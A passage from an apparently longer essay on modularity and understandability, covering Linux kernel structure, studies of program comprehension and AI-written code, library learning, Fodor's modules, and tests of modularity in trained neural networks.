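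4. **Block layer.** The request joins a queue, where the kernel may merge it with requests for neighbouring blocks. Neither ext4 nor the viewer has to deal with competing requests from other programs.
5. **Driver.** The driver writes a command in the form this type of drive accepts and signals the drive, which copies the data into memory and notifies the processor when it has finished. The driver hides the format of the commands.

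The virtual file system hides how files are stored on disk, much as Parnas's CHAR function hid how lines of text were stored. A programmer can add a new file system by writing the functions in the table, without changing the photo viewer. Below the driver is another layer, the drive's own software, which decides which memory cells hold each numbered block and doesn't expose their locations to the kernel.

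Linux is less neatly divided than this sequence suggests. The `read` call has kept the same form for decades, but the interfaces inside the kernel change often. When kernel developers change one, they may have to edit hundreds of drivers that use it. Leemhuis notes that people have long asked for fixed interfaces between drivers and the rest of the kernel, like those in Windows, but he objects that these would need extra, error-prone code for compatibility with older versions. Most drivers also have full access to the kernel's memory, so the interfaces can't stop a faulty graphics driver from overwriting data that belongs to ext4.

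### Measuring the links

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) tried to measure how modular Linux is. They made a table with a row and a column for every source file, and marked a cell whenever the file in that row used something in the file in that column. They then followed chains of these links, because if file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C might affect A. Their measure, *propagation cost*, is the share of cells marked once these indirect links are included, with each file counted as linked to itself.

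Suppose a program has four files, where A uses B, B uses C, and D stands alone. A is linked to three files (itself, B and C), B to two, and C and D to one each. That makes seven of 16 possible links, a propagation cost of 44%, which means that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 44% of the files on average.

One study compared Linux with Mozilla, the web browser that Netscape released as open source in 1998. It used versions of similar size, with about 1,700 files each. Propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, was about 5% for Linux and about 17% for Mozilla, so a change to a typical Mozilla file could reach nearly 300 others. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers reorganised the code to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3%, lower than that of Linux.

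The reorganised browser still did much the same job, so the job had not required the earlier tangle. This matters for the length objection because it means a tangled solution is not evidence that the task itself can't be divided. The comparison is limited, though, because propagation cost counts every link equally, including links through a well-designed interface. In Parnas's second division, for example, the output module depends indirectly on line storage, but changing how characters are packed would not affect it. The study also didn't test whether programmers found the reorganised browser easier to understand.

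### What it means to understand Linux

When people say that engineers understand Linux, they may mean that engineers can find the right place to look, understand a particular module, or know the whole system. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

Finding the right code in Linux is easier than the kernel's length suggests. The code for ext4 is in the `fs/ext4` directory, and the MAINTAINERS file lists the people responsible for each part of the kernel. Even so, programmers spend a lot of time finding things. In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information during Software Maintenance Tasks*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) watched programmers repair and extend an unfamiliar program. The programmers searched for code that looked relevant, followed its links to other code, and went back and forth between the pieces. They spent about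 35% of their time moving within and between files. Many searches failed because a name or some other clue had misled them.

Understanding a module takes longer still. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded more than 3,000 hours of work by 78 professional developers, and estimated that they spent about 58% of their time trying to understand code. Modules clearly don't make code quick to understand. In the kernel, even the interface may take time to learn. For example, a function may be safe to call only while the caller holds a particular *lock*, which stops other code from changing the same data, and the function's list of inputs doesn't show this requirement.

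An older experiment shows a problem with reading only the relevant lines. In *Mental Models and Software Maintenance*, Littman, Pinto and colleagues (1987) asked experienced programmers to add a feature to a personnel database program of about 250 lines. Some traced how data moved through the whole program before they changed anything, while others read only the parts that seemed to matter for the new feature. The programmers who traced the whole program succeeded, and the others failed because they missed interactions between distant parts.

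The study was small, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more thorough ones may have been better programmers to begin with. But if the result holds more widely, selective reading is safe only where the parts interact through their interfaces. A programmer can trace data through a module of a few thousand lines but not through all of Linux, so understanding how the module interacts with the rest of the system depends on whether its interface is accurate.

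In *The Dirk and Linus show comes to Seoul*, Corbet (2015) reports that Torvalds was asked whether anyone understands the whole kernel and answered that nobody does. Torvalds said that some people have a good overview and that he generally knows whom to blame for a given problem, but that deep understanding is spread across a large number of developers. According to MacSurfer's *Even Linus Torvalds doesn't completely understand the Linux kernel*, he gave the same answer at a later conference. He said that years of looking at patches (proposed changes) had taught him the big picture and that he could tell whether a patch was right or wrong. The part he still worked on actively was the virtual file system.

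The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, describes Torvalds's role similarly. In his account, Torvalds holds the kernel's design concepts in his head and works out with the people in charge of each part whether a direction is worth taking. He doesn't usually examine patches line by line.

Torvalds has also been less confident. Around 2012, as the kernel was reaching 15 million lines, he told a German newspaper that it had become "too complex" and that even its individual parts had become very complex. Perry reports in *Linux Kernel Grows Past 15 Million Lines of Code* that Torvalds feared the day when an error would appear that nobody could evaluate. The kernel has nearly tripled in size since then. Its developers still find and fix errors at a high rate, which is good evidence that they can work on it, but doesn't show how many faults, including security faults, remain unnoticed.

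So Linux supports the claim that a large group can maintain a system that no member fully understands, provided that each part has someone who knows it and some people have a good overview. This is narrower than the claim people often use Linux to support.

Linux also has the advantage that its programmers choose the boundaries, names and explanations partly to help other programmers. By Phoronix's count, the November 2026 source contains 4,993,604 lines of comments, or about one for every six lines of code, and none of them affects what the computer does. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017), 72 professional developers found errors in otherwise identical code about 19% faster when the names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations.

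### Where interfaces fail

In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, which holds that every non-trivial abstraction lets through some of the details it is meant to hide. One of his examples was files stored on a remote computer. Linux's virtual file system lets a program read such a file with the same `read` call as a local one. But if the network connection fails, the call may wait for minutes or forever. A programmer who wants to know why a photo viewer has frozen then has to know that the file is read over a network, because the viewer's code and the description of `read` don't explain the failure.

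Leaks like this tend to appear when something goes wrong, which is when people most need to understand the system. A programmer working on the viewer can ignore the network for years and then need to learn a lot about it quickly.

An interface can also fail because other programs depend on behaviour it doesn't specify. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, noticed that if a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation says. Programmers call this *Hyrum's law*.

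A clear case arose in Linux in 2009, when ext4 was replacing an older file system called ext3. Many programs saved their settings by writing a new file and then renaming it over the old one. Strictly, they should also have had the kernel confirm that the new contents had reached the disk. Few did, because ext3 usually wrote the contents within about five seconds anyway. Ext4 waited longer in order to run faster. When computers crashed during the wait, some users found their settings files empty after restarting.

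The interface had not changed, and ext4 complied with it fully. Theodore Ts'o, who maintained ext4, argued that the programs were at fault, but he still changed ext4 to write file contents sooner in these cases. Anyone who had read only the interface's official description would have judged ext4's original design safe. Predicting the trouble would have required knowing how thousands of other programs used the interface.

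Interfaces are still useful despite both problems, since most reads are from working disks and most programs kept their settings. But the official description of an interface is shorter than a full description of what the rest of the system relies on, and a reader can't tell from the official one alone how much is missing.

### When AI writes the code

Segerie and Gédéon propose having AI write a system as plain code. Their proposal depends on the code staying well divided as it grows and on people continuing to understand it. The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it comes from ordinary software.

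In *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), the software analytics company GitClear sorted 211 million changed lines of code by type of change. Moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganising old code to reuse it, fell from about 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2024, while copied lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. Copying undermines modularity because someone who corrects one copy may not know the others exist. The trend coincided with the spread of AI coding tools, but GitClear could not tell which lines AI had written, so the tools may not be the whole cause.

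*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted. The complexity measure is based on how convoluted the branches and loops inside each function are, so it is better evidence of whether the insides of modules are readable than of whether the modules are separable.

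An experiment at Anthropic came closer to a system written entirely by AI. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a roughly 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux. Carlini wrote tests and left the programming to the models. Towards the end, new features and corrections often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems without fully succeeding. This looks like a loss of separability, though Carlini didn't measure the links between the parts. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, which may do better.

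People can also lose track of well-organised code if they didn't write it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete short tasks with a code library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code, so the loss isn't inevitable. However, the study tested people learning a new library, not the long-term owners of a large system.

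People still control what goes into Linux itself. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reported in August that AI tools were reviewing existing code and reporting errors, while people wrote the corrections. By November the tools were also suggesting more and more patches, and It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* adds that these are often rewritten.

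The amount of work going into the Linux kernel has grown quickly. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counted 19,671 changes accepted during the roughly two weeks when new work enters the kernel, compared with 12,468 for version 7.0, four releases earlier. Torvalds thinks AI is the main reason and was happy to see the work arrive early in the cycle, when there is still time to test it. The article describes kernel maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" by AI-generated error reports and patches. Torvalds says the understanding of Linux is spread among these maintainers. The hours they spend sorting through reports leave them less time to learn the code.

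## Total length and the length a reader needs

A program divided into modules is still a program, so its total length, including shared routines, can't be less than L, the irreducible length of the task. Modules usually make a system longer because they add interfaces. But they can reduce the length a reader needs, and the size of that reduction depends heavily on what the interfaces include and leave out.

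### A reading-length calculation

An imaginary system has 10,000 modules of 500 lines each, or 5 million lines in all. It has ten main parts, each with ten smaller parts, and so on for four levels, with the modules at the fourth. Every part at every level has a 20-line summary of its interface.

Suppose a programmer wants to know why the system rejects a certain date. She reads the ten summaries at the top, picks the part that handles forms, reads the ten summaries inside it, and carries on until she reaches the module that checks dates. She then reads that module in full:

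4 levels × 10 summaries × 20 lines + 500 lines = 1,300 lines

That is about one line in 3,850. The 11,110 summaries make the system only about 4% longer. A system ten times as large would need one more level, so she would have to read only 200 more lines.

These figures depend on the summaries being short. If each summary has 400 lines, a reader must read 4 × 10 × 400 + 500 = 16,500 lines to answer the same question, and the summaries nearly double the length of the system.

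Undeclared dependencies add more reading. Suppose the date module also depends on 1% of the other modules in ways that their interfaces don't state. That adds 100 modules, or 50,000 lines. The extra reading grows in proportion to the system, so at ten times the size it would be 500,000 lines. This estimate is optimistic because the programmer would also have to find the relevant modules, which the interfaces don't identify. Propagation cost doesn't measure the real percentage of undeclared dependencies, since it also counts declared ones.

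Some questions are about every module. To find out whether any part of the system ever sends customers' addresses to another company, someone may have to read all 5 million lines, unless a reliable interface or an automatic check rules the behaviour out for many modules at once.

### Lists, hierarchies and tangles

Five million lines could also form a list or a tangle instead of this hierarchy. In a *list*, such as a dictionary, the entries are independent, so correcting the entry for "heron" has no effect on the one for "kettle". In a *hierarchy* with narrow interfaces, the parts do affect each other, but only through a few stated inputs and outputs. In a *tangle*, such as a budget spreadsheet in which nearly every cell feeds into nearly every other, the effect of each part depends on most of the others. With 1,000 cells, almost half a million pairs might interact, not counting larger combinations.

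The table shows what a reader can do with each kind of description.

| | Check one entry | Predict one case | State a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Yes, by reading the entry | Yes, if the list covers the case | Usually not |
| Hierarchy | Yes, by reading the part and the interfaces it uses | Yes, by following the parts involved | Yes, as far as the interfaces are accurate |
| Tangle | No, because the right value depends on the other entries | Only by running the whole system | Only from observation, and it may fail in new cases |

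A list can be enormous and impossible to shorten, yet cause a reader little trouble. Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons are mostly of this kind, and so are the 1,515 word patterns in the program that judges whether a sentence is positive. No principle sums up such a list, but a reader can easily check whether "dreadful" is on it. Lists therefore fail if understanding means having a general rule, but they do very well if it means being able to find and correct the reason for a particular answer.

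Real systems mix all three kinds. The lists of control registers in Linux's AMD driver sit inside a hierarchy, which helps explain why Torvalds could tell developers to ignore changes to them.

L measures the total length of the description a task needs, whether that description is a long list, a hierarchy or a tangle. So even if L is huge for vision and language, the objection is much stronger if those tasks need tangles than if they need long lists or hierarchies.

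### How reuse shortens code

Suppose ten programs each contain the same 12 lines for checking a date, 120 lines in all. A programmer can move those lines into a shared routine, which takes 13 lines including one for its name, and replace each copy with a one-line call. The total falls to 23 lines. In general:

saving = uses × (lines replaced − lines per call) − lines in the definition

The saving here is 10 × (12 − 1) − 13 = 97 lines. If the routine is used only once, the saving is 11 − 13 = −2 lines, so the code gets longer.

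Reuse can't make a program shorter than L either, because the shortest program already includes all the reuse that saves length. But ordinary code is usually much longer than the shortest equivalent program.

Reuse can also increase reading length. If the date module calls 30 shared routines and the programmer has to read a 20-line summary of each, she reads 1,900 lines instead of 1,300. The extra 600 lines save her reading later only if she meets the same routines again in other modules.

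*Library learning* is the automatic search for reusable routines. *DreamCoder*, an influential system published by Ellis, Wong and colleagues in 2021, takes a collection of small problems, each defined by one or a few examples. It writes programs for them in a simple language, looks for pieces that recur across the programs, and adds them to the language as new routines. It also trains a neural network to predict which routines will help with a new problem. The next round starts from the expanded language, so later routines can build on earlier ones and the library becomes a hierarchy.

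A routine that captures a more specific pattern saves more each time it appears, but it appears in fewer programs. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) score a pattern by multiplying its size by the number of programs that contain it. One of their examples has three programs of three symbols each. A pattern that fixes only the first symbol fits all three programs and scores 1 × 3 = 3, while one that fixes the first two symbols fits two programs and scores 2 × 2 = 4. They prove that finding the best single pattern is NP-complete even for flat lists of symbols, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on large collections.

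Practical systems therefore try to rule out most candidates early. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced a widely used tool called Stitch, which builds patterns from the general to the specific. *ReLay* (2026), which applies library learning to code that lays out analog chips, has a search of the same type:

1. Start with very general patterns that are mostly blanks, such as "draw a shape on some layer at some position".
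2. For each pattern, work out the most it could possibly save, and drop it if that is less than the best saving found so far.
3. Make the remaining patterns more specific. Each blank either stays as a parameter, which the caller fills in, or takes a value that recurs in the programs.
4. Add the best pattern to the library, rewrite the programs to use it, and begin again.

According to *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), Stitch can guarantee that its routines are the best available, but it doesn't use the laws of algebra, so it would treat a + b and b + a as different code. Other tools recognise such equivalences.

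The total length includes the library as well as the analyses that use it. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) applies the method to grammatical analyses of jazz pieces, which have a total size of 87 in the basic grammar. With one library shared by all the pieces, the analyses shrink to 27, but the library adds 31, for a total of 58. With a separate library for each piece, the analyses shrink to 28, but the libraries add 47, for a total of 75. Most of the benefit of sharing came from storing fewer routines.

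### Whether the routines are readable

The formula for savings does not account for readers. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites Perl golf, a game in which programmers compete to write the shortest Perl program for a task, and the winning entries are notoriously incomprehensible.

Their own system, Librarian, asks a language model for several ways to rewrite a group of programs around a shared library. It discards any version that passes fewer tests than the original, and chooses the version with the lowest value of:

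−log p(library) − the sum, over all programs, of log p(program, given the library)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, so the total is the number of bits required to encode the text using that model. Fairly long code that looks familiar can therefore take fewer bits than a cryptic one-line trick. On competition problems, Librarian cut this measure by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The rewritten programs also passed slightly more tests than the originals.

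Four judges compared pairs of rewritten programs for 19 problems to test whether people liked the results. Their choices agreed best with the language-model measure, though the plain token count also predicted them reasonably well. This is weak evidence about readability. The judges didn't know the scores, but they were members of the research team, and their instructions put the most weight on whether routines would be reusable. Nobody tested whether they could state correctly what a routine did. Also, programs that score as short on the language-model measure are short only relative to a model that already encodes what normal code looks like, as with Mehta and colleagues' 200-word descriptions.

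About 38% of Librarian's routines were used only once. By the line count above, such routines make the code longer, though a well-named one can still help a reader.

Other researchers have addressed readability separately from compression. In *LILO* (2023), Grand, Wong and colleagues combine Stitch with a language model that documents each routine, because compression alone produces routines without meaningful names. *ReLay* limits each routine to eight parameters and requires that programs from at least three independent design groups use it. Without the second rule, the library could fill up with routines that reflect one group's habits. Such rules presumably reduce compression somewhat, since they exclude routines that would have saved tokens.

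The interface also affects whether anyone benefits from a library. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents design 15 libraries and gave them to other agents, who used them to write programs. The score combined the correctness and simplicity of those programs and didn't count the length of the library itself. Libraries by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.9 out of 100, against 46.6 for established libraries written by people and 34.3 for no library at all. When programs contained unnecessary code, the cause was a rigid or awkward interface in 64% of the sampled cases and a missing capability in 14%. The agents often rewrote things the library already offered. So current models can design libraries that compete with human ones, at least for other AI agents, though the study didn't test whether people could read them.

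### What people choose to write

Several experiments have studied the programs people write when they can define their own subroutines. Most use Lightbot, a game in which the player programs a robot to walk around a grid and switch on lights. The player can store a sequence of instructions as a subroutine and call it repeatedly.

People value short programs. Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, designed puzzles in which the shortest program sends a robot on a long detour. In one puzzle, the shortest route took 46 actions, and the researchers could compress it only to 29 instructions. Another route took 87 actions but was repetitive enough to need only 22 instructions. Players who could use subroutines tended to write shorter programs that made the robot take more actions.

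Length alone doesn't explain which programs people write. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) analysed the programs that 171 people, most of whom had no programming experience, wrote for ten Lightbot tasks. In one task, 59 people wrote a program that used the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on light" three times. Only one person wrote an equally short program that used a different subroutine twice, though that program took the robot three fewer steps. Shorter programs earned larger bonuses, but in another task 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program built on one short, frequently used subroutine, and only three wrote a 15-instruction program with more subroutines and less reuse.

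Correa and colleagues compared several statistical models of these choices. The best model made a subroutine more likely each time the program had already used it, and some version of this model performed best on all ten tasks. People who wrote the more common programs also finished faster and ran fewer tests.

Before the analysis, the researchers standardised about half of the programs. In 13% of them, they inserted calls wherever an existing subroutine would fit, which by itself increases reuse. They report similar results when they control for this. They also removed subroutines that were called only once. These had appeared in 28% of the programs, so people may find it useful to divide a program even where nothing repeats.

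*Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that comes closer to reading. 77 people saw a robot's route and were asked to reconstruct the program behind it. Their programs were longer than randomly chosen programs for the same route and had fewer levels of nested subroutines. In one example, a person's program has 33 instructions and a machine-made one has 26. The shorter program nests small subroutines inside larger ones, so a reader has to keep track of more levels at once.

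People also seem to choose routines with future work in mind. Hernandez Cano and colleagues had 60 people build a series of geometric patterns and let them save any piece for later. In one version, each group of four patterns shared a hidden piece. The pieces people saved shortened the whole series more than those chosen by an algorithm that only compressed past solutions. A library learner that only compresses past solutions may therefore miss the routines people would find most useful, though the researchers haven't yet built one that predicts future tasks.

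The preference for reuse in Lightbot may not extend to ordinary programming. *Cost–benefit considerations have limited effect on the decision to exert cognitive effort* reports that programmers tended to avoid writing reusable functions, and that most of their decisions didn't depend on how often a task repeated. When they only had to plan, 24 out of 50 intended to use a function in every task with repetition. The preference in Lightbot may be partly due to the four empty subroutines shown on the screen.

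These studies mostly examine what people write. They suggest that the hierarchies people find natural aren't always the shortest, but they don't measure how well a second person understands what was written.

### Why the shortest programs are hard to read

Short programs are obscure partly because they leave out clear names and comments, which add length. They are also obscure because a search for the shortest program merges parts that only happen to coincide. Taken far enough, this makes unrelated parts of a hierarchy depend on each other. Suppose a shop's software adds 20% to prices for sales tax and 20% to wages for night shifts. One routine that adds 20% to any number would be shorter than two, but when the tax rises to 21%, a programmer who edits that routine also raises everyone's night pay. Information hiding treats the two rates as separate decisions and puts them in separate modules,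 which duplicates a few lines.

Removing repetition also takes away something that helps readers. After seeing ten drivers with the same layout, they know roughly what to expect in the eleventh.

A readable program is therefore usually longer than L, but if the extra length lies in clear interfaces, it can still reduce reading length.

### Most long programs have no short algorithm

Long programs rarely have a much shorter algorithm behind them that a person could learn instead, as Seiller (2026) shows in *Mathematical Informatics*. Seiller defines an algorithm as a diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation such as "divide and keep the remainder". A program *implements* the algorithm if it results from replacing each label with code. An algorithm is *succinct* if its size is at most f(n) for a program of size n, where f(n), such as the square root of n, becomes a vanishing fraction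 of n as n grows. Seiller shows that the proportion of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero.

The proof is the same counting argument that applies to records of coin flips. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits. Under the square-root rule, a succinct algorithm for a 10,000-bit program has at most 100 bits, and there are fewer than 2^101 strings that short. If a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into one program, fewer than one 10,000-bit string in 2^9,899 has a succinct algorithm.

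The fixed procedure is essential because without it, every program would implement a one-step diagram labelled "recognise the image", with all the real code hidden behind the label. Such a diagram is short but explains nothing, and the top-level summaries in a hierarchy can be just as empty.

Seiller suggests that we shouldn't expect a neural network with generic weights to have a succinct algorithm. This is right for weights chosen at random, but training selects a tiny and very unusual fraction of the possible weights, so the result doesn't show whether a trained network is among the exceptions. The result also concerns the program's text, not only its behaviour. A ten-line calculator program followed by a million random digits that it never uses has no succinct algorithm in this sense, but its behaviour is easy to explain.

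A program also doesn't need a succinct algorithm to have a short reading length. Suppose nobody can shorten any of the 10,000 modules in the imaginary system by even one line. The 5 million lines then have no small algorithm behind them, but the programmer working on the rejected date still reads only 1,300 lines, as long as the interfaces are short and complete.

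## What counts as a module in a trained network

Nobody writes interfaces for a trained network, so researchers who look for modules in one have to decide what to look for. They have used the word for at least four things:

- A *weight cluster* is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network.
- *Specialised neurons* all serve one function, so switching them off harms that function and leaves others mostly intact.
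- A *separable subspace* is a set of directions in the activations that carries one function. A single neuron can contribute to several subspaces.
- An *interface module* is a module in the software sense, which other parts use only through its interface.

A small hypothetical network can count the cats and dogs in a picture without giving each count its own neuron in the last hidden layer. One of that layer's two neurons holds the number of cats plus the number of dogs, and the other holds cats minus dogs. For five cats and three dogs, the activations are 8 and 2. The output layer halves their sum to get the number of cats (5) and halves their difference to get the number of dogs (3).

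If we switch off the first neuron, the network outputs one cat and minus one dog. If we switch off the second, it outputs four of each. Both counts are wrong each time, so neither neuron is specialised. All the connections to the output are equally strong, so that layer has no weight clusters either. But the activations (8, 2) can be written as 5 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1). Removing the (1, 1) part leaves (3, −3), for which the network outputs no cats and three dogs. Removing the (1, −1) part instead leaves (5, 5), which gives five cats and no dogs. The network therefore has two perfectly separable subspaces.

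Weight clusters can exist without specialisation. Suppose a larger network consists of two complete copies of this one, connected only at the output layer, which averages their answers. The copies are obvious clusters, but each does both jobs, and switching one off halves both counts.

Specialised neurons can also lack a short interface. Suppose 500 neurons only count cats. If the next layer reads only the one that holds the final count, someone studying the rest of the network can ignore the other 499. If each neuron in the next layer combines all 500 with different weights, a description of what the rest of the network relies on has to cover all 500.

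### Fodor's encapsulated modules

The best-known philosophical account of modules, Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), is about human minds. Fodor revived the old idea that the mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. He listed nine typical marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic way of breaking down. The most important is *encapsulation*, meaning that a module cannot draw on most of what the person knows. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, he compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own private database.

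Fodor's simplest example is a reflex. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. Fodor thought perception is much more sophisticated than a reflex, because it has to infer what is in the world from incomplete signals, but is likewise cut off from a person's beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them.

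Fodor made the same argument about *parsing*, the step that works out the structure of a sentence. An English parser can use only the sounds it receives and its stored grammar and vocabulary. *Fodor's Legacy*, in *Inference*, illustrates this with "the banana bit the linguist", which listeners understand even though they know bananas don't bite.

General reasoning is different, in Fodor's view, because anything a person knows may turn out to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) quotes his example that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone could find the connection. People also judge a belief by how well it fits everything else they believe, and a mechanism with a small private database can't do that. Fodor expected the most general kinds of thinking to be the least understood, because science succeeds where it can isolate simple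 subsystems that behave roughly the same alone as they do within the larger system.

If networks are organised like Fodor's minds, the reply from modular software should work better for vision and grammar than for reasoning. But networks may be organised differently, since they learn from different data and under different constraints. Fodor's account of people is also disputed. When a noise replaces the first sound of "*eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the last word is "orange", they hear "peel". This suggests that a sentence's meaning affects which sounds people hear.

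Defenders of encapsulation reply that many such effects come from judgement rather than perception. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light one. The difference disappeared in a follow-up when experimenters told people to report only how far away the target looked.

Fodor's modules also differ from Parnas's. Encapsulation restricts what information gets into a module, so someone who wants to predict what an encapsulated parser will do needs to read only the parser, its database and its input. Parnas's information hiding instead restricts how much other parts of a program can depend on a module's internals. A reader can therefore understand a program that calls his line-storage module without reading the module's code.

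Later writers loosened the definition. Barrett and Kurzban argue in *Modularity in Cognition* that evolutionary psychologists mainly mean functional specialisation when they talk about modules. Specialised neurons would satisfy that definition without being encapsulated.

### Early tests on trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for weight clusters. They treated each network as a web of neurons, with links as strong as the weights between them (ignoring whether a weight was positive or negative). An algorithm divided the web into 12 groups, and they scored the division with a measure called n-cut:

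n-cut = the sum, over all groups, of (strength of links leaving the group / total link strength of the group's neurons)

With 12 groups, n-cut is 0 if no links run between groups and 12 if every link does. Simple networks with random starting weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4, and training usually lowered the score.

A lower score might mean only that training produces a few large weights and many tiny ones. To check this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled networks. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet were all more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Among smaller networks, simple digit recognisers were typically more clustered than their shuffled versions if their training included *dropout*, which switches off random neurons at each step. A mid-sized image network usually was not, unless training combined dropout with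 *pruning*, the removal of small weights.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, a task where processing each half separately would help. These networks were more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on pairs of identical digits. But their raw n-cut was no lower, so this is weak support for the hypothesis.

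An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used "modularity" and "clusterability" interchangeably. This can confuse readers, because n-cut depends only on the weights, so a low score doesn't show what any cluster does or whether two clusters do the same thing.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead. They froze a trained network and then trained a *mask*, which keeps or deletes each weight, to preserve performance on one part of the task with as few weights as possible. The remaining weights formed a small subnetwork for that part. They masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights.

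Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The masks, which mark the weights each operation needs, overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation in a simple feedforward network, it tended to perform that operation even when they requested the other, which is evidence of some specialisation.

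They then tested reuse by training networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They ran the feedforward network on one pair at a time so that it could use the same weights for both additions, but it shared hardly any. Deleting the weights for the first addition cut accuracy to 20% on the first and left it at 94% on the second. Deleting the weights for the second gave 21% on the second and 92% on the first. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, separated the two additions even more cleanly.

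That is a double dissociation between two parts that do the same job, so parts can be separable without being reused. A person reading this network would have to work out twice how it adds.

A longer series of tasks gave a similar result. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. A network needed only a new first layer to undo each scrambling, but it relearned most of the later layers for each task until it ran out of free weights. Csordás and colleagues got it to share its later layers by biasing each new mask towards weights already in use. They suggest that ordinary networks cannot easily send data from different places to one shared part, because the weights that move the data also change its form.

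Csordás and colleagues also tested networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone and other verbs in combinations, then tested it on combinations with "jump". Accuracy fell sharply, and in a recurrent network the mask had deleted almost half of the output layer's weights for jumping. They conclude that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. But training the mask selects a small subnetwork that is good enough for the training examples, and the full network may normally use a different one.

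In the image recognisers tested, some weights mattered almost exclusively for one class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

### Directions that mix neurons

None of these methods would find the cat and dog subspaces in the invented network, because they sort neurons or weights and never combine them into new directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared three ways of dividing activations, each more flexible than the one before:

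- A *permutation* only sorts the neurons into groups, so it can find specialised neurons and nothing subtler.
- A *rotation* can use directions that mix neurons, as long as the directions are at right angles to each other. It separates (1, 1) from (1, −1) in the invented network.
- A *bounded linear map* can also use directions that are not at right angles, and can stretch some directions more than others up to a limit.

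The linear map might be necessary if, for example, one neuron holds cats plus dogs and the other holds dogs alone. Cats then lie along the direction (1, 0) and dogs along (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. Rotation preserves that angle, so separating them completely takes a linear map that uses "first neuron minus second" as one coordinate and "second neuron" as the other.

With each method, Saha and colleagues divided the activations into a subspace for each of two chosen functions and a *residual* for everything else. Every permutation is also a rotation, and every rotation is also a bounded linear map, so the least flexible method that works indicates how the network arranges the two functions.

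Their strongest evidence comes from small recurrent networks of 256 neurons. They fitted each map so that each subspace held enough information for its own function. Then they ran the network on new trials and set one subspace to zero at every time step. They scored the result as:

score = the smaller intended drop in accuracy − the larger unintended drop

If this is negative, the score is 0. One set of networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and an extra input specified which to report. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8%, but on colour only to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace reduced accuracy on colour from 87.2% to 55.8%, but on motion only to 84.6%. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so a perfect separation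 would score only about 0.37. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero on these networks.

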